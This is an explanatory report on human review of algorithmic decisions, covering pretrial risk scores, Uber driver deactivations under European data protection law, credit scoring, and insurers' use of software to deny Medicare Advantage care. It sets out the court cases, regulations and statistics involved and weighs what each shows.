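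Seeing the PSA did not significantly reduce the judge's mistakes, and there was no clear sign that it helped the judge choose which recommendations to reject. But following the PSA in every case would have been worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who would have committed no offence if released on a signature bond. So the freedom to depart from the score probably spared some people in Dane County unnecessary bail.

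A difference in the tools may explain why this seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic study. The mid-Atlantic city had built its tool from data on its own defendants, and the scores predicted misconduct well. Dane County's scores did not, and a reviewer has more chance of improving on software that is often wrong. The Dane County analysis is also limited by its use of interim data, which Ben-Michael and colleagues present as an illustration of their method. Another weakness, which *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out, is that the original analysis of the trial covered a single judge, who could have been one of the better ones.

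The newest results come from four counties in Utah, where Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests. Judges there make the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. The PSA recommended release without bail for about two-thirds of defendants. Cash bail was still imposed on roughly 80 per cent of those defendants when the judges did not see the recommendation, and on 72 per cent when they did. The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA, whereas the Dane County judge had usually been more lenient. Letting judges override the PSA can therefore increase or reduce the use of cash bail, depending on the judge.

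### When prediction is the wrong question

A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released. It doesn't estimate whether bail would change that. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types:

| Type | If released without bail | If the judge imposes cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
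| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

Bail prevents a crime only for "preventable" defendants, but they ordinarily get the same high risk score as "hopeless" defendants because both types would be arrested again if released. Nobody can observe a defendant's type directly, since each defendant gets only one decision. Imai and colleagues instead assign losses to bail, new crimes and regret over unnecessary bail, then estimate which system does better on average.

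In Utah, whether the PSA improved decisions depends on how heavily one weighs those harms. The worse one considers bail itself to be, the more often decisions made with the PSA are better than those made without it, because the PSA made judges more lenient. For some combinations of weights, the data don't show which is better. People who disagree about how bad it is to jail a harmless person can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same trial results about whether the PSA helped.

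This supports a common reply to studies of overrides, which is that judges must consider the defendant's liberty, treat people fairly and give reasons, as well as predict. In a talk on this research, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai (2025) adds that people may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable".

The mid-Atlantic study compared a judge who valued freedom highly and released 95 per cent of defendants with an algorithm that also released 95 per cent. Her leniency therefore did not count against her, which weakens objections to the findings that appeal to liberty. But the comparison treats every detention as equally harmful. If a judge released a slightly riskier woman who would lose her job and her flat in jail, and detained a slightly safer man who would lose neither, the study would count this as poor prediction, although it might do less harm overall.

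The law in that city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who pursued other aims would have been breaking it, perhaps for a good reason. Angelova and colleagues checked whether such aims explained their results. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm, and the results were similar for defendants of different races, ages and education levels, and for charges of differing seriousness. These checks can't rule out every humane motive, but no such motive explains why a judge would detain a low-risk defendant because of a crime that somebody else had committed.

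The evidence on fairness in these studies is mostly unfavorable to the judges. The Kentucky judges used their discretion less generously for Black defendants. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller racial gaps, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for equality.

None of these studies measured whether defendants got a hearing or reasons, so they don't refute the claim that a defendant deserves both. But a judge who makes up her mind before a five-minute video call, or who never sees the defendant, provides very little of either. A court that keeps human judges so that defendants get a hearing and reasons would have to give those judges time to listen.

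## Uber's driver deactivations and the European rule on decisions made by software alone

The American judges saw a risk score but made the bail decision themselves. European law restricts decisions made by software alone, and some of the most important cases about this restriction concern the ride-hailing company Uber. When Uber deactivates a driver's account, the driver can't take trips or earn money through the app. Dutch courts and regulators have dealt with these cases because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000.

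### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that software makes alone, using personal data, and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Choosing which advertisement someone sees usually doesn't have such an effect, but cutting off their income probably does. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle. A driver therefore doesn't have to object before the rule protects her.

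An organisation may still let software decide alone in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights,
- the person has explicitly consented.

Even then the organisation has duties, as the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

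In an invented case, Samir Haddad drives for Uber in Lyon. One evening a closed bridge adds six kilometres to a trip. The software classifies the trip as a detour taken to raise the fare and suspends his account.

Uber would have trouble fitting this into any of the exceptions. Consent has to be free, and Samir's would hardly be free if he had to give it to work. A law might authorise some automatic checks for fraud, but Uber would have to point to one. Uber could also argue that it needed the software to perform its contract with him. But European regulators say in their joint guidelines that a decision isn't "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work, and Uber could have asked somebody to look at Samir's route. The regulators' example of a possible necessity is an employer who gets tens of thousands of applications for one job and can't practically sift them by hand.

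### The review team in Kraków

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on the first cases, brought by British and Portuguese drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber told the court that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that staff in Kraków, Poland, then investigated, with two of them having to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. The court accepted this account and held that software alone had not made the decisions. It also thought an automatic temporary block had no lasting effect on a driver, so Article 22 did not cover it. But it ordered Uber to give some of the drivers the data behind the accusations. In a separate ruling the same day, the court found that Ola, a rival company, had made a solely automated decision when its software docked a driver's pay.

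In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about the human review in Kraków, holding that Uber had not shown it to be much more than symbolic. Nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them, and the company had not explained the reviewers' qualifications. The court therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions, which entitled the drivers to information about how Uber had reached them.

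Both courts heard about the same procedure, but the District Court was satisfied with a description of how reviews were supposed to work, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the reviewers had really exercised judgement. A reviewer's signature is much less likely to meet the second standard. That standard also makes the company responsible for providing the evidence, which makes sense because Uber knows how long its reviewers spent on a file and what they could see, while a driver in Birmingham has no way to find out what two people in Kraków did.

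The ruling doesn't prove that the reviewers approved everything the software flagged. They may have cleared many drivers, who would have had no reason to sue. Records of those decisions would have been good evidence of real review. Uber needed to produce such evidence and, in the court's view, did not.

The drivers won their case but still did not get their information. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports that the District Court later ordered Uber to pay them €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day. Uber argued that it had to protect trade secrets. It also said that "very specific circumstances" had led it to flag the accounts and that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

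A daily penalty of €4,000 means little to Uber, whose worldwide turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, or roughly €122 million a day. If Uber valued keeping its fraud detection secret even slightly, it could easily have chosen to pay the penalty rather than explain its decisions.

### The 2026 fine

The Dutch authority's case began with a different group of drivers, in France. Brahim Ben Ali led them, according to *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026), a press release from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people obtain their data from apps. He and 170 others went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation. The French regulator, CNIL, received the organisation's complaint in 2020, and the Dutch authority was responsible for investigating it, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

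According to the Dutch authority's account, quoted in Paganini's *When the Algorithm Fires You* (2026), Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. If it detected signs of fraud or the ratings fell too low, it deactivated the account automatically. "There was no human assessment here," the authority concluded. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automatic decisions, which breached a separate article of the GDPR.

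The reason for a deactivation matters, because the rulings on Kraków and the fine concern different practices:

| Uber's decision | Part played by staff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary suspension for suspected fraud | None, according to the Dutch authority | Fine, under appeal |
| Temporary suspension for low ratings | None, according to the Dutch authority | Fine, under appeal |
| Permanent deactivation for persistently low ratings | None, according to the Dutch authority; Uber disputes this | Fine, under appeal |
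| Permanent deactivation for alleged fraud | Staff in Kraków reviewed the case | Court of Appeal: Uber had not shown that the review was more than symbolic |

Sources differ on when the violations took place. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) and The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* give 2020 to 2022. The Dutch authority gives 2018 to 2022, as does the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, adds that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and that there was no final court decision as of 8 October 2026.

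Uber rejects both the finding and the size of the fine. In Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), the company says the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that drivers get human review and can appeal. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's position that fraud suspensions were usually brief and never became permanent without human review.

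The two sides also disagree about whether Uber ever automated permanent deactivations. The Dutch authority says that software sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. But DutchNews.nl reported the company as saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivated accounts through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. Both reports paraphrase Uber, so the discrepancy may come from the reporters. Neither side had published the full decision when The Next Web wrote about it, and outsiders can't yet judge the evidence.

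Uber argues that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and excludes drivers whom the software suspended temporarily, and the Dutch authority has published no total. The figure may even hurt Uber's case. One employee could have reviewed fewer than three deactivations a week, so Uber can hardly claim that it had too many cases for people to handle.

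The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover rather than on a sum for each driver. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. A fine of this size is much more likely than €4,000 a day to change what a large company does, but a court may annul it. PPC Land cites an analysis which found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines has been annulled or is still being contested.

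### Whether a short suspension matters

Temporary suspensions are the harder part of the case. Uber says they were usually brief, and in 2021 the District Court thought a temporary block was not serious enough for Article 22 to apply. The Dutch authority now takes the opposite view. CNIL explains that a driver with a blocked account can't make trips or earn money.

The effect of a suspension depends on how long it lasts and on the driver's finances. Suppose Samir earns €120 a day and rents his car for €250 a week. A twenty-minute suspension costs him almost nothing, but a three-day suspension costs him €360 in income while he still pays for the car. On the first day, he may not know whether it will last three days or three months.

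There is a reasonable argument for letting software suspend drivers before a person checks. If somebody is picking up passengers with a stolen driver's login, Uber shouldn't wait for an employee to review the case. But Sterling's examples in this case are less urgent: unnecessary detours and drivers who accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Uber could refund a passenger for a detour the next morning, after somebody had looked at the map, so these suspicions don't seem to justify cutting off a driver's income before anyone checks them.

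### When a credit score is already the decision

Uber both ran the software and deactivated the drivers. In lending, one company often calculates a score and another decides whether to lend, which makes it less clear who made the decision.

SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will pay their debts. In the case that reached the Court of Justice, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

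The Court of Justice held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

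Even careful staff can therefore work on a case without deciding it. The appeal judges suspected that reviewers in Kraków were approving the software's conclusions. A loan officer might instead spend an hour checking an applicant's identity, payslips and rent, but if the bank refuses everyone with a score below a certain number, the score still determines the outcome.

The court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", and a refusal rate alone can't show whether a bank does so. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to each of two banks, and each bank refuses 980 of them. The first bank looks only at the score. The second reads every application and finds that most of the applicants really can't afford the loan. Only the first has clearly let the score decide. To tell the banks apart, a court would need to know what they did with applicants whose papers contradicted the score, much as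 researchers in Allegheny County looked at what hotline workers did when the score was wrong.

Treating the score as the decision also makes mistakes harder to correct, because the lender grants the loan but only SCHUFA can correct the score. A woman with a false debt on her record may have to persuade SCHUFA first and then go back to the lender, which has no duty to keep the offer open in the meantime.

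Courts have applied the reasoning beyond large loans. PPC Land reports that a German court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations. In August 2026 a court in Berlin upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

### What a person needs in order to contest

To benefit from a right to contest an automated decision, people have to know that software made the decision, understand it well enough to dispute it, reach someone who can change it, and get something worthwhile if they win. Uber's drivers had trouble with all four.

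PersonalData.IO says its research found the deactivations were automated, with no warning and no opportunity to appeal. Uber says drivers can appeal. Both could be right, because Uber is describing its current practice and PersonalData.IO helped with complaints about earlier events. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for a human when an automated system makes a decision about them.

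In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained how much detail people should get about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which supplies such assessments. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

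The court linked this directly to the right to contest, because people can't effectively challenge a decision they don't understand. But its suggestion would not always give them enough information to mount a challenge. Uber could tell Samir that his account would have stayed open if the trip had been four kilometres shorter. That explanation would be accurate and easy to understand, but he couldn't defend himself without knowing which trip it was. With the date and route, he could find the notice about the closed bridge.

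*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* raises much the same objection to technical explanations in general. Samir agrees that he drove the extra distance but disputes what it shows about his honesty. To contest that, he needs to see the accusation and the evidence, as he would if a manager had accused him.

Companies have a fair reason to keep some details secret, since a driver who knew how long a detour the software would flag could cheat by staying just below the limit. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires a company that claims a trade secret to show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. Uber could also tell Samir which trip was in question without revealing the limit. The Dutch authority's April 2026 draft guidance on explanations also covers trade secrets.

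Even when drivers get good reasons for a deactivation, they still need a reviewer who will listen. Uber's *Fairness in the driver seat*, a page for American drivers, describes an online Review Center that explains why a driver lost access and how to submit relevant information. It says "a real person" evaluates every appeal. Uber's *Deactivation review* promises meaningful human review at all stages of an investigation, and advance notice when possible. These policies are a clear improvement on the process that the Dutch authority describes. But Uber also told the Amsterdam courts that people reviewed its decisions, and a promise of human review doesn't show how much time reviewers have or how often drivers win.

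Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australia* reports that an Australian tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a delivery rider whose customer rating had fallen below 85 per cent. Uber's employees were involved, but they concentrated on the rating and did not consider the rider's side. The tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary". A customer may give a low rating because the restaurant was slow, and the rider could have explained this to the employees.

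The rider at least got his account back. The Dutch fine, if it stands, will go to the state and not to the drivers. PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Reuters that the association is preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers. A driver who lost his account in 2018 may have since sold his car and found other work, so reopening it now would be of little use to him.

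### What the Platform Work Directive adds

In October 2024, the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, a separate law for people who work through apps. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive's rules on automated decisions cover self-employed workers as well as employees, which matters because companies such as Uber have often treated their drivers as self-employed.

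Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This goes further than Article 22, because a platform can't avoid the rule by getting the worker's consent or by arguing that automation is necessary for the contract. The directive also expressly covers suspensions, so Samir would not have to prove that three days without work affected him significantly.

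He would be entitled to written reasons by the day the suspension took effect. He could ask for a review, and the platform would have to give him a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform would have to correct it or, if that was impossible, compensate him. It would also have to take steps to prevent such decisions in future, including changing the software if necessary. An appeal could therefore lead to changes that protect other drivers, which Australia's tribunal could not achieve when it cancelled individual Robodebts.

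These rights to reasons and review apply to decisions that software supports as well as those it makes alone. In the Kraków case, the drivers' access to information depended on whether the human review had been real, and they needed two rounds of litigation to prove it had not been. Under the directive, a platform that used software to flag a driver would have to give the driver reasons even if its staff had investigated thoroughly.

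The directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee their automated systems the training and authority to override decisions, and bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. This should reduce the fear of blame that can keep people from overruling software. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how these systems affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part.

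Even when the law requires a human to take the decision, it can't make that person think about the case, so the review could still be nominal. Workers will probably have to argue in court that it was, as the drivers did in Amsterdam, but they should have better evidence because the platform will have given them written reasons. Vague reasons that could apply to any driver would suggest that nobody had looked closely at the case.

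The directive protects only people who do platform work, so borrowers and benefit claimants still depend on Article 22, which may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land reports that, under the proposal, an organisation could let software decide alone even where a human could have made the decision. A bank could then defend an automated refusal as necessary for the contract even if a loan officer was available to read the file.

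## Health insurance denials and the patients who appeal

Uber's drivers complained that nobody had really reviewed their cases, and American patients say much the same about health insurers. A clinician usually has to sign before an insurer can refuse care as medically unnecessary, but the patients' lawsuits are about how much of the decision software had already made by then. Most patients who appeal win, but those in the private plans that cover millions of older Americans appeal only slightly more than one in ten refusals.

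### From a doctor's request to a denial

Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. The government pays for care itself in traditional Medicare, while private insurers provide the benefits under contract in Medicare Advantage, which had 33 million members in 2024. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, 99 per cent of Medicare Advantage members need *prior authorisation*, their insurer's approval in advance, for some services. These are usually expensive services, such as chemotherapy and hospital stays.

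An insurer can ask whether care is medically necessary before it starts, while the patient is still in a facility, or when the bill arrives. Software can help at each point by checking a request against the coverage rules and approving it at once, predicting how long a patient will need nursing, or picking out bills where the treatment doesn't match the diagnosis. Software that can only approve requests may waste money, but it can't refuse care itself. However, a person reviews the requests it doesn't approve and may treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse them.

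In Medicare Advantage, federal rules require a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review a request before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. In a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, describes how it handles these decisions. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages patients' stays in nursing facilities; the company renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. According to the filing, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all doctors, decides.

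The design is sensible on paper because either a coordinator or a doctor can approve a patient's request, but only a doctor can deny it. The staff numbers don't show how long the doctors spend on each case.

### nH Predict and the end of a nursing stay

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. In November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit alleging that a program called nH Predict had replaced doctors' judgement.

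According to the newsletter, nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others. UnitedHealth says the program estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function she will regain and what help she will need at home, so that staff can prepare for her discharge. The company denies using it to refuse care. It says only medical directors refuse care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that somebody appealed on Lokken's behalf and that it did not cover the services he received after the refusal.

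However, UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. The program could therefore affect patients even if every doctor ignored it. Suppose two women break their hips on the same day, and nH Predict estimates 16 days for one and 24 for the other. If the coordinators schedule their reviews accordingly, a doctor could end the first woman's coverage eight days before anyone considers ending the second's.

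Each additional review gives reviewers another chance to end a patient's coverage by mistake, though a review that correctly finds she needs more care does her no harm. If each review has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly ending a stay, a patient who goes through three has a 14 per cent chance of wrongly losing her coverage. Somebody has to choose a date, and UnitedHealth says that the coordinator, not the software, is ultimately responsible for the schedule.

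A more serious allegation concerns the coordinators' freedom to disagree with the program. According to the newsletter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and staff who missed it reportedly risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If coordinators had to meet the target for every patient, they would have almost no discretion, even if their job description gave them some. If the target applied to the average across many patients, individual stays could vary much more.

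The plaintiffs also have some before-and-after evidence. The *Order* (2026) issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota on 9 March cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the allegation, but naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time, so the software's effect can't be separated from theirs. The higher rate also doesn't establish that the additional denials were wrong.

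The 90 per cent error rate that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed. The complaint also alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2 per cent of denials. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials would go unchallenged. The reversals are therefore very weak evidence about the program's accuracy.

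### What the court will and won't decide

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them, leaving only those based on the insurance contract. UnitedHealthcare wrote in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about claims, so the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients argue that they paid premiums for a review process that the company replaced with nH Predict.

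The case therefore depends on a kind of right to a human decision, although this one comes from a contract. The court does not have to determine whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation, so the patients might win even if an independent doctor would have agreed with every denial. UnitedHealth might win by showing that doctors actually made the decisions, even if they made them badly.

The March order gives the patients access to evidence that outsiders rarely see. UnitedHealth has to produce documents about how nH Predict works, what the company expected to gain from it and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. It also has to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. Those records should help settle whether the 1 per cent target existed and how strictly managers enforced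 it. The company does not have to produce the source code or underlying data, but this matters less than it would in a dispute about accuracy, because the patients mainly need to know what the staff did with the predictions.

The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, and it has not certified the case as a class action. In May, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). These dates may have changed, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and told the parties to propose new dates for others (*Scheduling Order*). Georgetown Law's list of filings shows another scheduling order on 18 September.

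### PxDx and denials in batches

The insurer Cigna faces a separate lawsuit over PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system that compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to the complaint, PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. Cigna is contesting the case. The court's *Minute Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to request class certification, and the last brief on that request is due in February 2027.

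At one claim a second, a doctor could deny 3,600 claims in an hour, compared with 12 at five minutes each. If the allegation is true, the doctors can't have read the patients' records before signing the denials, and their review was nominal, like the symbolic review a Dutch court suspected at Uber.

Some of the denials could have been correct. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, software can apply that rule without a doctor's review. But a patient might have a second condition that justifies the test and doesn't appear on the bill. A doctor would have to open the patient's medical record to find it.

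### What the appeal figures show

Insurers received 52.8 million requests for prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage in 2024, according to KFF. They refused 4.1 million of them, or 7.7 per cent, in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. The share appealed has risen from 7.5 per cent in 2019, but the success rate has stayed above 80 per cent every year.

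In one year, about 470,000 refusals led to an appeal, and insurers eventually approved about 380,000 of those requests at least in part. Each of those patients may have waited for care because of the refusal. These reversals are a strong reason to make the first decision more reliable, and for anyone with a plausible case to appeal.

But these figures don't show that four in five denials are wrong. As with other appeals, the people who appeal aren't typical of everyone who is refused, and 3.6 million denials were never appealed. Suppose every reversed denial was a mistake and every upheld one was correct. If all the unchallenged denials were also correct, about 9 per cent of all denials would be mistakes, and if they were all wrong, about 98 per cent would be. The appeal results alone are compatible with anything in between.

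A reversal also isn't always proof of a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document the insurer needed. If a surgeon's office forgets to attach a scan and sends it with the appeal, the first reviewer may have been right to refuse and the second right to approve. The patient has still had to wait, but better forms would help her more than a better reviewer would. KFF's figures also count partial reversals as successful appeals, such as when an insurer refuses 14 therapy sessions and then allows 10.

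Comparing insurers by their denial rates can be just as misleading. KFF reports each insurer's requests per member and the share it denied. Multiplying the two gives a rough number of denials per 100 members.

| Insurer | Requests per member | Share refused | Refusals per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
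| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth refused the largest share of requests and Elevance the smallest, but their members faced about the same number of refusals. An insurer that requires approval for routine care will approve most requests, which lowers its denial rate without making it more generous. Centene refused far more requests per member than the others, and it also reversed 95.5 per cent of the refusals that its members appealed. This suggests a problem with Centene's first decisions or with the paperwork it receives, and it would make sense for a regulator to look into that first.

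In traditional Medicare, by contrast, people appealed 6.4 per cent of refusals in 2022, the last year with comparable figures, and won 28.7 per cent of those appeals. The two programmes check different services, so the lower success rate doesn't prove that the government's first decisions were better.

### Why sick people rarely appeal

A Medicare Advantage member can go through five levels of appeal:

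1. The insurer reconsiders its decision. The member normally has 65 days from the date on the refusal to ask for this.
2. If the insurer still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer.
3. An administrative law judge can hold a hearing, if enough money is at stake.
4. The Medicare Appeals Council can review the judge's decision.
5. A federal court can review the Council's, again only above a certain sum.

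For care that hasn't started, the insurer generally has up to 30 days to reconsider, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm the patient. KFF's success rate covers only this first level of appeal, in which the insurer reviews its own denial.

A patient whose stay in a nursing facility is about to end has much less time to appeal. In an invented case, Ruth Adler, who is 84, is recovering from a broken hip. On Tuesday the facility hands her a notice that her insurer will stop paying on Thursday. She has until noon on Wednesday to request a fast decision from an outside reviewer. She may be in pain, on strong medicine or unable to hear well on the telephone, and her daughter may be at work in another city. If she stays and loses, she has to pay for the extra days herself, which at $400 a day would come to $2,800 for a week. Going home would cost nothing, so she may leave even if she has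 a good case.

A patient would also have to appeal before she knew the detailed reasons for the refusal. UnitedHealth explains that Medicare requires two documents when covered care ends: a notice that coverage is ending, and a "detailed explanation" that the patient gets only if she appeals.

Illness can't be the only reason people don't appeal. Members of CVS Health's plans appealed 19.9 per cent of refusals in 2024 and members of Kaiser's appealed 1.6 per cent, and differences in patients' health are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Doctors' offices can file many of these appeals, so the rate may depend partly on how much time their staff have and how difficult each insurer makes the process. Kaiser is also unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals and works with its own group of doctors.

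One of UnitedHealth's defences in the nH Predict case is that some plaintiffs did not complete the appeals process before they sued. If the court accepts this, people who were too ill to appeal could lose their claim that no doctor had really decided their case, as well as the care itself.

### Laws that put a clinician in charge

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny or reduce care as medically unnecessary. Software may assist, but it must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about a group. The law also requires insurers to review their software's accuracy periodically.

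Since 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. According to KFF, the rule also stops these plans from using prior authorisation to restrict coverage more than traditional Medicare does. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending a patient's care. This guidance covers the conduct that the nH Predict plaintiffs allege, though Lokken's coverage had ended in 2022.

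Newer state laws go further in some respects. Texas prohibits automated systems from making even part of a decision to refuse care. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal made on medical grounds, use independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's wording addresses nominal review more directly, because a doctor who confirmed a batch of refusals without opening the files would break the law even if she were qualified to sign.

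State laws, however, generally wouldn't help Ruth, because federal law displaces most state insurance rules in Medicare Advantage. They are also hard to enforce, because a signature doesn't show that the doctor considered the patient's case. None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review or requires independent doctors to check a sample of denials. California's periodic reviews come closest, but they test the software rather than the person who decides.

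CMS has begun to collect more detailed figures on prior authorisation. In 2026 it is running a pilot that records requests by plan and type of service, and it expects to extend this to every Medicare Advantage plan in 2027. Regulators could then see, for example, whether one plan refuses far more nursing care than another with similar members. They could use the figures to decide which plans to investigate, but somebody would still have to read the files to find out whether the refusals were right.

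### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted review

Many older Americans choose traditional Medicare because it rarely requires prior authorisation. In January 2026, CMS began requiring it for more services in six states under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The six-year trial covers treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. A technology company in each state uses AI to check requests against Medicare's existing rules. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that only appropriately licensed clinicians may recommend against payment.

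There is a reasonable case for checking some of these services. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700 per cent in two years, which worried the health department's inspector general.

The payment system is harder to defend because a company can earn money when its clinician refuses a request. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* quotes CMS's plan to give the companies "a percentage of the savings associated with averted wasteful, inappropriate care". CMS says it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026).

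The penalties' effectiveness depends on how often wrongful refusals are discovered. Suppose a company earns $200 by refusing an injection and has to return the money if somebody proves the refusal wrong. If only one wrongful refusal in ten is discovered, the company keeps $1,800 from the other nine. The penalty for the tenth would have to be more than $1,800 to make wrongful refusals unprofitable. Penalising high appeal rates could also backfire, because a company can reduce appeals by making it harder to appeal instead of making better decisions.

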